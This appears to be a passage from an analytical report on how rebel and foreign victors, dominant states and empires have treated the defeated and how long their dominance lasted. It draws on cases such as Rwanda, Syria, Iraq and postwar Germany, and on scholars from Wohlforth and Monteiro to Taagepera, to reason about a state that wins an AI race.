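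Levitsky and Way's theory covers a small group of radical revolutions, and most rebel victories are less ambitious. It may also have a selection problem, since only movements that were already disciplined were likely to survive the reaction. But it gives a reason to expect victors who dominate their opponents to rule longer, because opponents who are treated mildly can still organise.

Victors can also split over time. In Ethiopia, the rebel coalition that won in 1991 ruled until it broke up in 2019. From 2020 to 2022, the party that had once led the coalition fought a very destructive war against the federal government.

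### Rwanda and Syria

Rwanda provides the best argument for outright victory. In 1994 the government's forces and allied militias killed more than half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a Tutsi-led rebel army, took the capital that July and ended the genocide. Fletcher Forum's *How Mass Atrocities End* observes that both this genocide and the Holocaust stopped only when the regimes responsible were overthrown. Both regimes diverted resources from their own war effort to the killing, so the prospect of losing the war did not deter them.

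The winners then killed too, on a smaller scale at home and later on a large one abroad. Soldiers of the new army shot into crowds of displaced Hutu at the Kibeho camp in April 1995, killing many. In 1996 Rwanda invaded Zaire to pursue the defeated forces. UN investigators concluded in 2010 that Rwandan troops and their Congolese allies had massacred probably tens of thousands of Hutu refugees there, including women, children and the sick.

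Rwanda has not seen large-scale fighting on its own soil since the late 1990s. Paul Kagame, who led the rebel army, has been president since 2000 and won 99 percent of the vote in 2024, according to the official count. Violence continued across the border in eastern Congo, where UN experts have reported that Rwandan soldiers fought alongside the M23 rebels, who captured the city of Goma in January 2025. The victory has lasted and brought peace at home, but the losers have almost no political voice, and some of the winner's security has come through harm to people in a neighbouring country.

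Syria's rebels won more suddenly. An offensive led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group, drove President Bashar al-Assad out of the country on 8 December 2024, after nearly fourteen years of war. The group's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became interim president, dissolved Assad's army and ruling party, and promised to protect minorities. He badly needed foreign governments to recognise him and lift sanctions, so he had the kind of incentive that Toft thinks makes victorious rebels moderate.

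Three months later, gunmen loyal to Assad attacked the new security forces on the coast. Government troops, allied factions and armed civilians responded by killing members of the Alawite minority, to which Assad belongs. The UN's Commission of Inquiry on Syria put the death toll at about 1,400, mostly civilians, but found no evidence that the central government had planned or ordered the attacks. In July 2025, fighting in the southern province of Suwayda, which has a Druze majority, killed more than a thousand people. Uzonyi's explanation assumes a winner that chooses to eliminate its enemies. In Syria, the new leader also lacked full control over the men who had fought for him.

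The losers have had little say in the new institutions. In October 2025 local committees selected most members of a new parliament, and the president was entitled to appoint a third. In January 2026 the government attacked the Kurdish-led force that held the north-east, took most of its territory, and reached an agreement to absorb its fighters into the national army. Less than two years after the rebels' victory, it is too early to know whether the regime will resemble Rwanda's. By Toft's standard of five years without violence, the war could not count as over before 2031.

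### Victory imposed from outside

In both cases, the victors were citizens of the country they took over. The winner of an AI race would be foreign to most of the people it defeated, so wars in which one state replaced another's government are a closer comparison. Political scientists call such a replacement foreign-imposed regime change.

Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, studied how long peace lasted after wars between states from 1914 to 2001. Peace lasted longer when one side had imposed a new government on the other, as the commitment problem would lead us to expect. A state that fears its defeated enemy will recover and attack again can install a friendly government, removing the people most likely to order the attack.

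In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Alexander Downes finds that such victories also make civil war in the defeated country more likely. He gives two reasons. The invasion may break up the defeated army but leave thousands of trained men armed and unpaid. The new leader also has to satisfy both the foreign power that installed him and the people he governs. He risks a revolt if he puts the foreign power first, but it may turn on him if he doesn't.

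These findings are compatible, because Lo and colleagues measure peace between the former enemies and Downes looks mainly at what happens inside the defeated country. Iraq illustrates both. After the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, the Iraqi state did not go to war with America again, so Iraq would count as a success in a study that looked only at wars between states. But the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, an insurgency followed, and by 2006 the country was in a civil war.

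Germany and Japan after 1945 are the usual counterexamples, but they differed from Iraq. Both had surrendered after total defeat, with their cities in ruins, and large Allied forces were present to punish resistance. Japan's emperor told his soldiers to lay down their arms, and Japanese ministries demobilised them under American supervision, so the state did not collapse. Both countries also had educated populations, industrial economies, working bureaucracies and some experience of elected parliaments. Downes and Jonathan Monten's *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) found that foreign-imposed regime change seldom produces democracy where conditions like these are missing.

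The occupiers also had a reason to be generous. American orders of April 1945 required the occupation forces to treat Germany as a defeated enemy and to do nothing to revive its economy beyond what was needed to prevent disease and unrest. The United States replaced those orders in July 1947, by which time it wanted a prosperous western Germany as a barrier to the Soviet Union. West Germany later joined the institutions that the Western allies were building. Without a Soviet rival, the first policy might have lasted longer.

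Even here, some of the losers fared badly. Governments in eastern Europe expelled millions of Germans after the war, with the Allies' consent, and hundreds of thousands died. The Soviet Union installed a dictatorship in eastern Germany and used tanks to crush an uprising against it in June 1953. Neither half of Germany went to war with its occupier again, but West Germans had elections and a free press by 1949, while East Germans had no free national election until 1990. The victory was equally complete in both zones, so the difference must come largely from who the victors were and what they wanted.

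### What restrained victors?

Moderate victors usually needed something they could not easily take by force. Museveni needed support at home and abroad, Sharaa needed foreign governments to lift sanctions, and the United States needed German and Japanese help against the Soviet Union. In Esteban's model, victors also have an economic reason to keep the losers alive when the losers' work is the main source of income. Such needs don't reliably protect the defeated, as the killings on the Syrian coast showed. The Nazis also kept murdering Jews whose labour they could have used in the war. The protection would probably be weaker still if the victor had AI systems that could do the losers' work. Such a victor might be rich enough to treat the losers generously, but it would lose less by treating them badly.

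Outsiders have sometimes stopped a victor from killing the people it had defeated. African Arguments' *How Genocides End* lists several murderous regimes that fell to foreign invasion, including Nazi Germany, the Khmer Rouge and Idi Amin's government in Uganda. Ending the killing was not the invader's main motive in any of these cases. The killing stopped because the regimes had also made enemies strong enough to defeat them.

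Outside powers can also protect the weaker side before anyone has won. Walter found that negotiations to end civil wars always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed when none did. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly, Toft is more sceptical and thinks such guarantees may even make a return to war more likely. An outside power can only help if it is strong enough to act against the winner, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage over all others would face no such power.

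The remaining factor is the victor's own politics. Harff found a higher risk of mass killing where the rulers were autocratic, held an ideology that excluded part of the population, or had committed genocide before. The contrast between the two Germanys is consistent with this. But only a democratic victor's own citizens can vote, and they may care little about foreigners. The United States had elections and a free press in April 1945, when it ordered its army not to rebuild the German economy.

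## Is a world with one dominant state peaceful?

Most countries in a world with one dominant state have never lost a war to it. They keep their own governments and armies, so the dominant state has to lead, pay or threaten them rather than give them orders as a conqueror would. Political scientists have debated for decades whether such a world is peaceful, and three well-known theories lead to different answers.

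### Three theories of dominance

According to hegemonic stability theory, a single dominant state provides order. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy. A leader could have kept its market open to other countries' unsold goods, lent abroad when private lenders stopped, and provided cash to banks in a panic. Britain could no longer do this, and the United States could have but didn't. Robert Gilpin applied similar reasoning to war in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, the dominant state makes and enforces the rules, and others go along because they benefit or because they can't resist. If other economies grow faster than the leader's, a rising state may fight to change the rules.

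The economic version treats order as a public good, meaning something that benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it. Suppose order costs C to supply and is worth B to all states together, and one state receives a share s of the benefit. That state will pay the whole cost itself if

sB > C

Suppose maintaining order costs 10 and produces a total benefit of 30. A state that receives 40 percent of the benefit gains 12, so it will pay the full cost alone. If the largest share falls to 25 percent, the state that holds it gains only 7.5 and won't pay. On this reasoning, order collapses when the leading state weakens.

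Duncan Snidal objected in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that this argument assumes states can't act together. Two states with 25 percent each would gain 15 between them, so they could split the cost if they agreed. Snidal also noted that a state strong enough to supply order can often force others to pay for it, perhaps more than it is worth to them. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explains why cooperation might continue after the leading state loses its dominance, because international institutions help governments check on each other and are easier to maintain than to build. If Snidal and Keohane are right, the world could have order without a dominant state, and the order a dominant state supplies might mainly benefit that state.

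Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958), holds that even the strongest challenger won't fight a much stronger leading state because it can't win, and that war is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order becomes about as strong as the leader. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this on the strongest states since 1860 in *The War Ledger* (1980). War broke out in five of the ten cases in which one rival was overtaking another of similar strength, and in none of the other ten. Twenty cases is a very small sample, though, and pairs of countries that fought each other in the same world war are not independent cases.

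Balance-of-power theory treats concentrated power as the threat. Its best-known modern advocate, Kenneth Waltz, argued after the Cold War that nuclear weapons had changed how some states protect themselves but had not put any authority above them, so each state must still look after its own security. He thought that even if a dominant state behaves moderately, weaker states will worry about what it may do later and will eventually balance against it.

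This is mainly a prediction about durability. In 1964 Waltz called an international system stable if it was both durable and peaceful, but by 1979 he required only durability.

### Why a wide gap might keep the peace

The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that American dominance was both durable and peaceful. In his view, no other country could hope to beat the United States in a war or a long rivalry, so none would try to replace it as leader. Balancing against the United States would demand so much that most states would side with it instead. The United States also had the means and the motive to maintain alliances and calm local disputes, and once it took sides in a dispute, nobody could doubt who would win.

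The last point addresses a common cause of war. Fearon's 1995 article, which describes the commitment problem, also explains that two sides may fight because they disagree about who is stronger, so each demands more than the other will concede. A wide enough gap in strength removes that disagreement, but a weak state can still misjudge whether the dominant state cares enough to fight. When Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he believed that the United States would let him keep it, a mistake he could have made even if he had judged American strength perfectly.

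Wohlforth wrote that his claim applied less strongly to rivalries between regional powers and to disputes involving states without close ties to the United States. He thought the main danger to the arrangement was American withdrawal.

The major powers have competed very little by military means for most of the period since 1991. Wohlforth acknowledges in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009) that many scholars doubt whether American dominance is the reason. Their doubt is reasonable, because the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other during the Cold War either, when neither dominated the other and both had nuclear weapons.

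### Why the dominant state might keep fighting

Twelve years after Wohlforth's article, Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, accepted that great powers cannot fight each other when only one exists. He argued that this leaves most kinds of war unexplained. He calls a state a major power if it couldn't match the dominant state's reach but could plausibly avoid defeat in an all-out defensive war, which in practice means that it has nuclear weapons. Minor powers lack even that protection. With these categories, his disagreement with Wohlforth looks like this:

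| Who fights whom | Wohlforth | Monteiro |
|---|---|---|
| Two great powers | Impossible | Impossible |
| The dominant state and a major power | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| The dominant state and a minor power | Unlikely, because resistance costs too much | Likely while the dominant state stays involved abroad |
| Two major powers | Unlikely, because the dominant state prevents it | Possible if the dominant state withdraws or is busy elsewhere |
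| Two minor powers, or a major and a minor power | His argument applies less here | Possible, especially if the dominant state withdraws |

Monteiro begins with the dominant state's choice of strategy. It can defend the existing borders, alliances and distribution of power, try to change them further in its own favour, or withdraw from other regions. He expects a newly dominant state to stay involved at first, because it inherits alliances from the previous period and because nobody can stop it from reshaping the world. War can then follow in these steps:

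1. The dominant state protects allies that have enemies nearby. Those enemies lose from the arrangement and are the likeliest to resist it.
2. A resisting state can't be sure that the dominant state will leave it alone. In a world with two great powers it could ask the other for protection. Now there is no other, and the major powers usually prefer good relations with the dominant state.
3. It therefore arms itself, if possible with nuclear weapons, which would make it safe from attack.
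4. The dominant state wants to stop it in time, because it could never again credibly threaten to overthrow a nuclear-armed government.
5. If the weak state gives in, it loses its best protection for certain. If it refuses, it may lose a war. It often refuses, and the dominant state attacks.

Both states face a commitment problem, because the weak state can't prove that it will never arm and the dominant state can't prove that it will spare a country that stays defenceless.

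A weak state may also start a war by misjudging what the dominant state will tolerate. Monteiro explains the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 Kosovo War this way. After Iraq's defeat, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." Serbia counted on Russia, but as the bombing continued, Russia pressed Serbia to accept NATO's terms.

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits the numbered steps better. The United States wanted a friendly government in Baghdad and an end to Iraq's suspected weapons programme, which turned out not to exist. Saddam expected France or Russia to prevent the war, or American voters to tire of casualties. France, Russia and China opposed authorising the invasion at the United Nations, but none did much to stop it. The war gave other countries a reason to arm faster. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told the Americans that their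 country had nuclear weapons.

Withdrawal would spare the dominant state's soldiers, but Monteiro expects it to leave other states freer to fight each other. He thinks a partial withdrawal would be worse, since weak states would still fear the dominant state and regional rivals would face less restraint. Other states may also find it easier to fight while the dominant state is busy with a war. In May 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, India found that Pakistani forces had crossed into the Kargil district of Kashmir, and the two nuclear powers fought for weeks. Monteiro counts this in favour of his theory, though he notes that Pakistan had begun planning the operation years earlier. The United States has never withdrawn from the world as a whole, so his predictions about withdrawal remain almost untested.

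In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, a summary of his book published the following year, Monteiro (2013) argues that a dominant state best preserves its military lead by defending the existing order while letting other major powers grow richer. In his theory, the same policy draws the state into frequent wars with weak states.

Michael Beckley disputed the book's account of the steps leading to war in a published exchange (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015). He pointed out that no country had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991. Weak states sought such weapons during the Cold War too, often because they doubted that their protectors would defend them. Both superpowers also fought weak states repeatedly in those years. Beckley thinks a dominant state has less reason to fight them, because a small country's defiance matters less when no rival can exploit it.

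Monteiro replied that Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea already had nuclear programmes when the Cold War ended. He argued that without a protector, each had more to gain from a bomb, and the United States risked less by attacking because no other great power would defend them. But he attributed only one major war to this mechanism, the invasion of Iraq. Libya's later experience is consistent with the fear of attack he describes. It gave up its programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government.

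### How many years at war?

Monteiro counts the United States as being at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years from 1990 to 2011. His source, the Correlates of War project's list of wars between states, has four that involved American forces in that period: Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001, and Iraq from 2003 to 2010. He counts a year if any of these wars was going on, which gives 1991, 1999 and every year from 2001 to 2011.

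He then compared these years with earlier periods. A "great-power year" is one year for one great power, so a decade with five great powers contains fifty. We calculated the last row of the table from his figures.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two great powers, 1946–1989 | One great power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
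| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| New wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Average time between new wars | 3.9 years | 14.7 years | 5.5 years |

Much of the difference that makes unipolarity look by far the most warlike arrangement in this comparison comes from the method. The fourth row gives the yearly rate for each great power, though Monteiro describes it as the chance that a war involving a great power would begin in any given year. Before 1945 there were usually several great powers, so such wars began more often worldwide than they did after 1990.

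Another problem with the 59 percent figure is that most of the thirteen years come from the long fights against insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq, after the governments the United States had attacked were gone. Counting only the years in which it fought another country's government (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003) lowers the share to four in twenty-two, or 18 percent, the same as in the period with several great powers.

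The Cold War figure also leaves out a comparable case, the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The United States alone spent thirteen calendar years fighting in Korea and Vietnam, so a total of fourteen can't include the Soviet war, which lasted from 1979 to 1989. Including it would raise the share from 16 to 28 percent. Even with these corrections, the American record after 1990 isn't peaceful. The United States attacked four governments in thirteen years, and only one of them had sheltered people who attacked the United States first. But the counts can't establish that war is more common with one great power than with two or several.

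Wohlforth (2012) raised the problem of the insurgencies in his review of Monteiro's article. He estimated that the two occupations accounted for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. He also found it hard to connect Monteiro's theory with the invasion of Afghanistan. That seems right, because the Taliban government had not been trying to build a deterrent. The United States invaded after al-Qaeda, which the Taliban was sheltering, attacked New York and Washington.

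Wohlforth conceded that his 1999 argument had depended on the United States choosing to stay involved abroad, and that it had covered only conflict among the major powers. But he still called unipolarity "The Most Peaceful. Ever. Period." He described Monteiro's measure as "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He wrote that the years since 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed, the chance that any given state is at war, military spending relative to output, or an individual's risk of dying in organised violence.

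Monteiro answered similar criticism in *A Reply to Josh Busby*. He wrote that the lack of peace was an observation about how often the United States had been at war, that he was not comparing types of system, and that he had made no claim about how deadly recent wars were. This doesn't fit well with *Unrest Assured*, which calls unipolarity the most conflict-prone system by at least two criteria. By 2015 he had retreated to a more defensible position. He wrote that wars are so rare that comparing systems is futile without decades or centuries of further data, and he claimed only that dominance creates its own paths to war.

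Monteiro and Wohlforth could both be right, since they largely measure different things. Monteiro asks how often the dominant state fights, while Wohlforth asks how much war there is in the world. Neither expects a great-power war while there is only one great power. Even Wohlforth's broader measure averages over places with very different experiences of violence. The Rwandan genocide and the Congo war of 1998–2003 both took place while American power was unchallenged, and the Congo war drew in several African armies.

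### Longer records

Longer data might help to separate the effect of dominance from the peculiarities of the United States. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey made an early attempt in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972). They combined population, industry and military strength into each major power's share of the total, and then measured how unequal the shares were:

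CON = √[(Σsᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here n is the number of major powers and sᵢ is each one's share. If four powers have a quarter each, CON is 0. If one has 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, it is 0.6, and if one has everything, it is 1. Singer and his colleagues found that greater concentration was associated with more war among the major powers in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth.

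In *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (1992), Edward Mansfield found that wars involving major powers began most often when power was moderately concentrated, and less often when it was either quite evenly spread or highly concentrated. If this pattern holds, a state moving from a modest lead to a very large one would eventually make such wars less likely, but the world might pass through a more dangerous stage first. The years he studied include no period with a single great power, so applying his result to one goes beyond the data.

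Comparing pairs of countries gives many more observations. In *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), Bremer found that war was less likely to begin between two states of very unequal power than between two closer to equality. This supports Wohlforth's expectation that most weak states will not fight a much stronger one. But weak states may avoid war by giving in, and one that meets every demand is at peace with the dominant state but still dominated by it.

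In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller found that states began using force against each other at a much lower rate after the Cold War ended. He found no sign that individual wars have become less deadly over the past two centuries. The drop in new conflicts fits Wohlforth's argument, but it happened only once, when the Soviet Union dissolved, many countries became democratic and the superpowers stopped paying for rival armies, so nobody can say how much of it came from American dominance.

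### Has the unipolar period ended?

Violence has risen since Wohlforth wrote his review. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 conflicts in 2024 that involved a government and killed at least 25 people in battle that year, then the highest number since its series began in 1946. Russia, a major power, invaded Ukraine in 2022, and deaths from organised violence that year were the highest since 1994.

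This counts against the idea that dominance is peaceful only if the United States was still dominant. In a 2023 article, Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argued that it was, and that the world was neither bipolar nor multipolar. In a response published by the Cato Institute, Joshua Shifrinson agreed that the United States was still the strongest country but argued that Brooks and Wohlforth's own indicators showed unipolarity was over. Jennifer Lind, in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024), compared China with earlier great powers and concluded that it was already one.

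This is partly a dispute about words. In earlier work, Brooks and Wohlforth called the concept of unipolarity "totally inadequate" for tracking how the American position has changed. They described the United States as the only superpower and put China in a separate category of its own. Under Monteiro's definition, the world stays unipolar until another state can sustain large military operations outside its own region, even if that state becomes as strong as the United States within it. In 2015 he thought China was at least two decades from being able to do so. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the American share of world military spending at 37 percent in 2024, while Monteiro reported nearly half for 2010.

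American officials have also changed how they describe the country's position. In January 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio called a world with one dominant power an anomaly of the years after the Cold War. The National Security Strategy of late 2025 criticised earlier leaders for seeking permanent American domination of the world. If these officials are right, the recent wars took place as American dominance was fading, which is when Gilpin and Organski would expect conflict. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right that the United States is still dominant, the same wars show that a great deal of fighting can happen while one state dominates.

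The United States has changed how it uses force less than this language suggests. It bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, seized Venezuela's president in a raid on Caracas in January 2026, and joined Israel in a much larger air war against Iran that February. Russia and China condemned these attacks but did not send forces to defend either country. Iran resembles the state in Monteiro's numbered steps because it had a nuclear programme and no great power was willing to fight for it. Venezuela had no nuclear programme, so it fits only his broader point that a weak state has nobody to turn to. The United States did not attack North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.

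### What a much larger gap would change

A lead in AI could in principle be far wider than the American lead of the 1990s. Its effect would depend heavily on whether the losing states' nuclear weapons still protected them.

If they did, Monteiro's theory would still apply. China or Russia would be safe from conquest, but states without nuclear weapons would face a stronger opponent and still have no protector. The winner might also find small wars easier to sustain. American casualties and voters' impatience helped to end the occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan, and a country that fought mainly with autonomous weapons would suffer fewer casualties and face less impatience at home. On the other hand, weak states might be even surer that they would lose, and give in without a fight. A state with enough autonomous weapons could also watch several regions at once, which would weaken the link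 that Monteiro suspects between Kosovo and Kargil.

Monteiro's theory would not apply if one state had a decisive strategic advantage. He writes that it would no longer hold if the dominant state could destroy every other country's nuclear forces in a first strike, because hierarchy might then replace anarchy. In 2011 he thought such a capability very unlikely. It would erase the difference between major and minor powers, leaving China as exposed as Iraq was in 2003. If the dominant state could also easily find and stop any weapons programme, wars over these programmes might end because no country could get far enough with one to provoke a war. Rebellion would remain possible, as it was in Iraq after the American victory.

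The transition to dominance could be more dangerous than the conditions before or after it. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have Iraq's reasons to resist and far greater means to do so. Power transition theory is a poor guide here because it mostly concerns challengers that are catching up, and in this case the leader would be pulling away. The commitment problem applies to both cases.

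Even a very large lead would not make the winner care about wars among other people. The peace Wohlforth describes depends on the dominant state choosing to stay involved, and greater strength makes involvement easier but not more likely. In 1994 the United States had no military equal, but it did not send troops to stop the genocide in Rwanda.

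## How long has dominance lasted, and what ended it?

Balance-of-power theory predicts that dominance will be brief. It is based mainly on modern European history, in which Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler each provoked a coalition that stopped him. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) tested the theory in *The Balance of Power in World History* with eight case studies from outside modern Europe. The case studies cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities, ancient India and China, the rise of Rome, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

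The contributors counted arms, alliances and copying the leader's methods as balancing. Joining the strongest power to beat a local enemy was the opposite, which political scientists call bandwagoning. In these cases the outcome "over and over again" was hegemony. The group's article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), concludes that more than two thousand years of evidence contradict any theory that predicts a tendency toward balance.

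Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why coalitions fail. Stopping a conqueror benefits every state, so each would like the others to do the fighting. States next to the conqueror may submit because they fear annihilation. States can also misjudge which rival is most dangerous. Around 200 BCE, for example, Rhodes, Pergamon and other Greek states asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon. Rome defeated Philip, and within sixty years it had destroyed Corinth and controlled Greece.

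An ambitious state can make cooperation even harder by offering some of its rivals a separate deal. The Chinese kingdom of Qin bribed officials in other kingdoms, broke up the alliances against it, and conquered its last rival in 221 BCE.

We can't estimate from eight cases how often balancing fails in general. The contributors didn't choose them at random, and some are famous because they ended in an empire. Most of these societies also lived by farming, so a conqueror who took land became richer and stronger. Conquering an industrial country with nuclear weapons is much less worthwhile. Still, the cases are enough to reject the claim that balance always returns. Daniel Nexon, who reviewed this book alongside three others, wrote in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory* that the stronger versions of the theory were untenable given the combined evidence.

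Evidence from Europe gives the theory more support. In *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999* (2005), Jack Levy and William Thompson found that the great powers tended to ally against the strongest land power when it was exceptionally strong. But their *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) found that great powers seldom allied against the leading naval power, and that they formed fewer and smaller coalitions when its lead was greater. Levy and Thompson explain that a large army threatens its neighbours' territory, whereas a naval power mostly wants access to markets.

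This could explain why no coalition formed against the United States after 1991. It also suggests that a leader in AI would meet less resistance if others expected it to sell them things than if they expected it to disarm them.

### When can a coalition stop the leader?

Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose modelled coalitions between states in *The Balance of Power* (1989). In the basic version, the world has a fixed quantity of resources, and each state wants to survive and to hold as much of it as possible. Any group of states with more than half of the total can take everything from the rest.

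Suppose three states, A, B and C, have 40, 35 and 25 units out of 100. Any two of them together have at least 60, which is enough to stop the third or destroy it. C therefore has reason to worry that A and B will divide its 25 units between them. But if A took more than 10 of those units, it would have more than half of the total and B would be its next victim, so B will let A take no more than 10.

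C can save itself by giving A those 10 units. A now has 50, B has 35 and C has 15. A has gained as much as it could have from the war, and B and C together have exactly enough to hold it to a draw. All three states survive, although none of them wanted a balance for its own sake.

If states A, B and C have shares of 55, 25 and 20, B and C together have only 45 and cannot stop A. A lead of a few units can therefore be decisive if it takes a state past half, and a coalition can stop that state only if it forms before then. Small states can be in danger even when no state has a majority. With shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10, any two of the larger states can win without the smallest, but one larger state and the smallest have only 40 together. The model predicts that the others will eliminate the smallest state because none of them needs its help.

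The basic model leaves out most of the reasons coalitions failed in the historical cases. In the model, states know each other's strength, can fight at any distance and lose nothing by fighting. The total number of units is also fixed, which excludes growth at home. Such growth could take a state from 40 units to 55 before anyone had a clear occasion to resist.

Two of its assumptions fit AI and nuclear weapons especially badly. The first is that allies can add their strength together, but two countries with mediocre AI systems may not be able to combine them into one excellent system. The second is that a majority can destroy any minority, but a small state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons may survive with very few units.

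### The lifespans of empires

Empires provide the longest record of how long dominance lasts. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured the territory of large states over five thousand years. He found that the median state spent 130 years above half its peak size. This figure did not change over the period, despite the invention of writing, gunpowder and the telegraph.

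Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, used Taagepera's earlier data and found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. The data cover 41 empires before 600 CE, which lasted a mean of about 220 years, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. The median is lower, at about 130 years (calculated for this report from the list that Discover reprints), because a few long-lived empires, such as Elam in what is now Iran, raise the mean.

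Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires and found the same pattern. If the risk of collapse is constant, the probability that an empire lasts at least t years is

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average lifespan, 298 years in his data. On this formula any empire has a 71 percent chance of surviving another century and a 3.5 percent chance of surviving another thousand years, whether it is new or already five centuries old.

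Ciliberti tested this formula statistically and found no conflict with the data. But he took τ from the same data, which makes the test too easy to pass. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) reached a different result in *The vulnerability of aging states*. Among 324 premodern states (a count given in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*), they found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off.

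| Study | Cases | Typical duration | Does the risk rise with age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taagepera | Large states over 5,000 years | Median of 130 years above half of peak size | Not tested |
| Arbesman | 41 empires before 600 CE | Mean of about 220 years | No |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 premodern states | – | Yes, for about two centuries |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires | Mean of 298 years, median of 210 | No |

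In each of these studies, empires became no safer as they aged. If that remained true, an order could not be permanent unless something reduced its yearly risk of collapse almost to zero.

The durations depend heavily on what counts as the same empire. Discover's list gives Qin China 290 years, although the Qin dynasty ruled all of China for only fifteen. The entry evidently includes the Han dynasty, since Taagepera treats successive regimes on much the same territory as one state if the gap between them is short. Ciliberti counts each Chinese dynasty separately but joins Rome to Byzantium. A long duration may therefore mean that a territory stayed united after its original rulers lost power.

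Taagepera also found that fast-growing states tended to shrink sooner. The typical state stayed above half its peak size for about three times as long as it took to grow from 20 to 80 percent of that size. If that ratio held for an AI race winner that took ten years to rise, its dominance would last about thirty years. But the ratio ranged from 0.5 to 15 in his data, and the winner might not need to absorb territory.

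No empire in these studies ruled the world. The British Empire, the largest, covered 35 million square kilometres in 1925, about 26 percent of the world's land outside Antarctica. The Mongol Empire reached about 18 percent. Every empire had outsiders who could attack it, shelter its rebels or outgrow it, but a singleton would have none.

The world has nevertheless become more politically concentrated. Taagepera estimates that five thousand years ago its land was as divided as if several hundred thousand states of equal size had shared it. By 1995, the equivalent number was 24. Extending his curve gives a single state around the year 4000, though he calls all such extrapolations highly speculative.

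### How dominance has ended

Coalitions have ended some bids for dominance, but often only after the leader had weakened itself. Napoleon defeated several alliances between 1805 and 1809, but in 1812 he invaded Russia and lost most of an army of about half a million men. Austria, Prussia and Russia then joined forces, with British money, and beat him at Leipzig in 1813. Assyria had also gone through a struggle over the throne before the Babylonians and Medes sacked its capital, Nineveh, in 612 BCE.

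Dominance can also end without a war when the leader's technology spreads. Britain banned the export of its textile machinery and tried to stop skilled workers from leaving. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789 and helped build a water-powered cotton mill in Rhode Island, largely from memory. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 23 percent in 1880 to 14 percent in 1913, while the American share rose from 15 to 32 percent.

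For a time Britain had the strongest navy. Monteiro recounts that its planners wanted a fleet as powerful as the next two combined. But Britain's dominance did not last. In 1922 it accepted equality with the United States in battleships, and the two countries never fought over the change.

Technology has sometimes spread slowly enough to help a new conqueror instead. Taagepera writes that light cavalry transformed the Middle East around 600 BCE and reached China about four hundred years later, where Qin used it against its rivals.

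Monteiro thinks nuclear weapons make dominance more likely to last, because a rising country that can already deter an attack has less reason to mount a full military challenge. Many scholars in the 1990s expected other great powers to catch up with the United States soon, but none did for at least two decades.

Overextension means that the costs of holding an empire grow faster than the benefits. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, turn this into an equation:

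dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt))

In this equation, x is the empire's size, r its natural rate of growth, α the rate at which administrative and other burdens accumulate, and t the number of years since its peak. Before the peak, t is negative, so the term in brackets is positive and the empire grows. Afterwards, the burdens outweigh the gains and it shrinks. The resulting curve fits fourteen empires closely.

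The close fit does not establish that overextension caused these empires to fall. Any empire that rose once and fell once will roughly match a curve of this shape. Nazi Germany is one of the fourteen, and it ended because Soviet, American and British armies destroyed it. Roman and colleagues also removed some abrupt changes from the data, such as the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90 percent of its territory between 1820 and 1822. They suspected a quirk of record-keeping, but Brazil's declaration of independence in 1822 would explain the loss.

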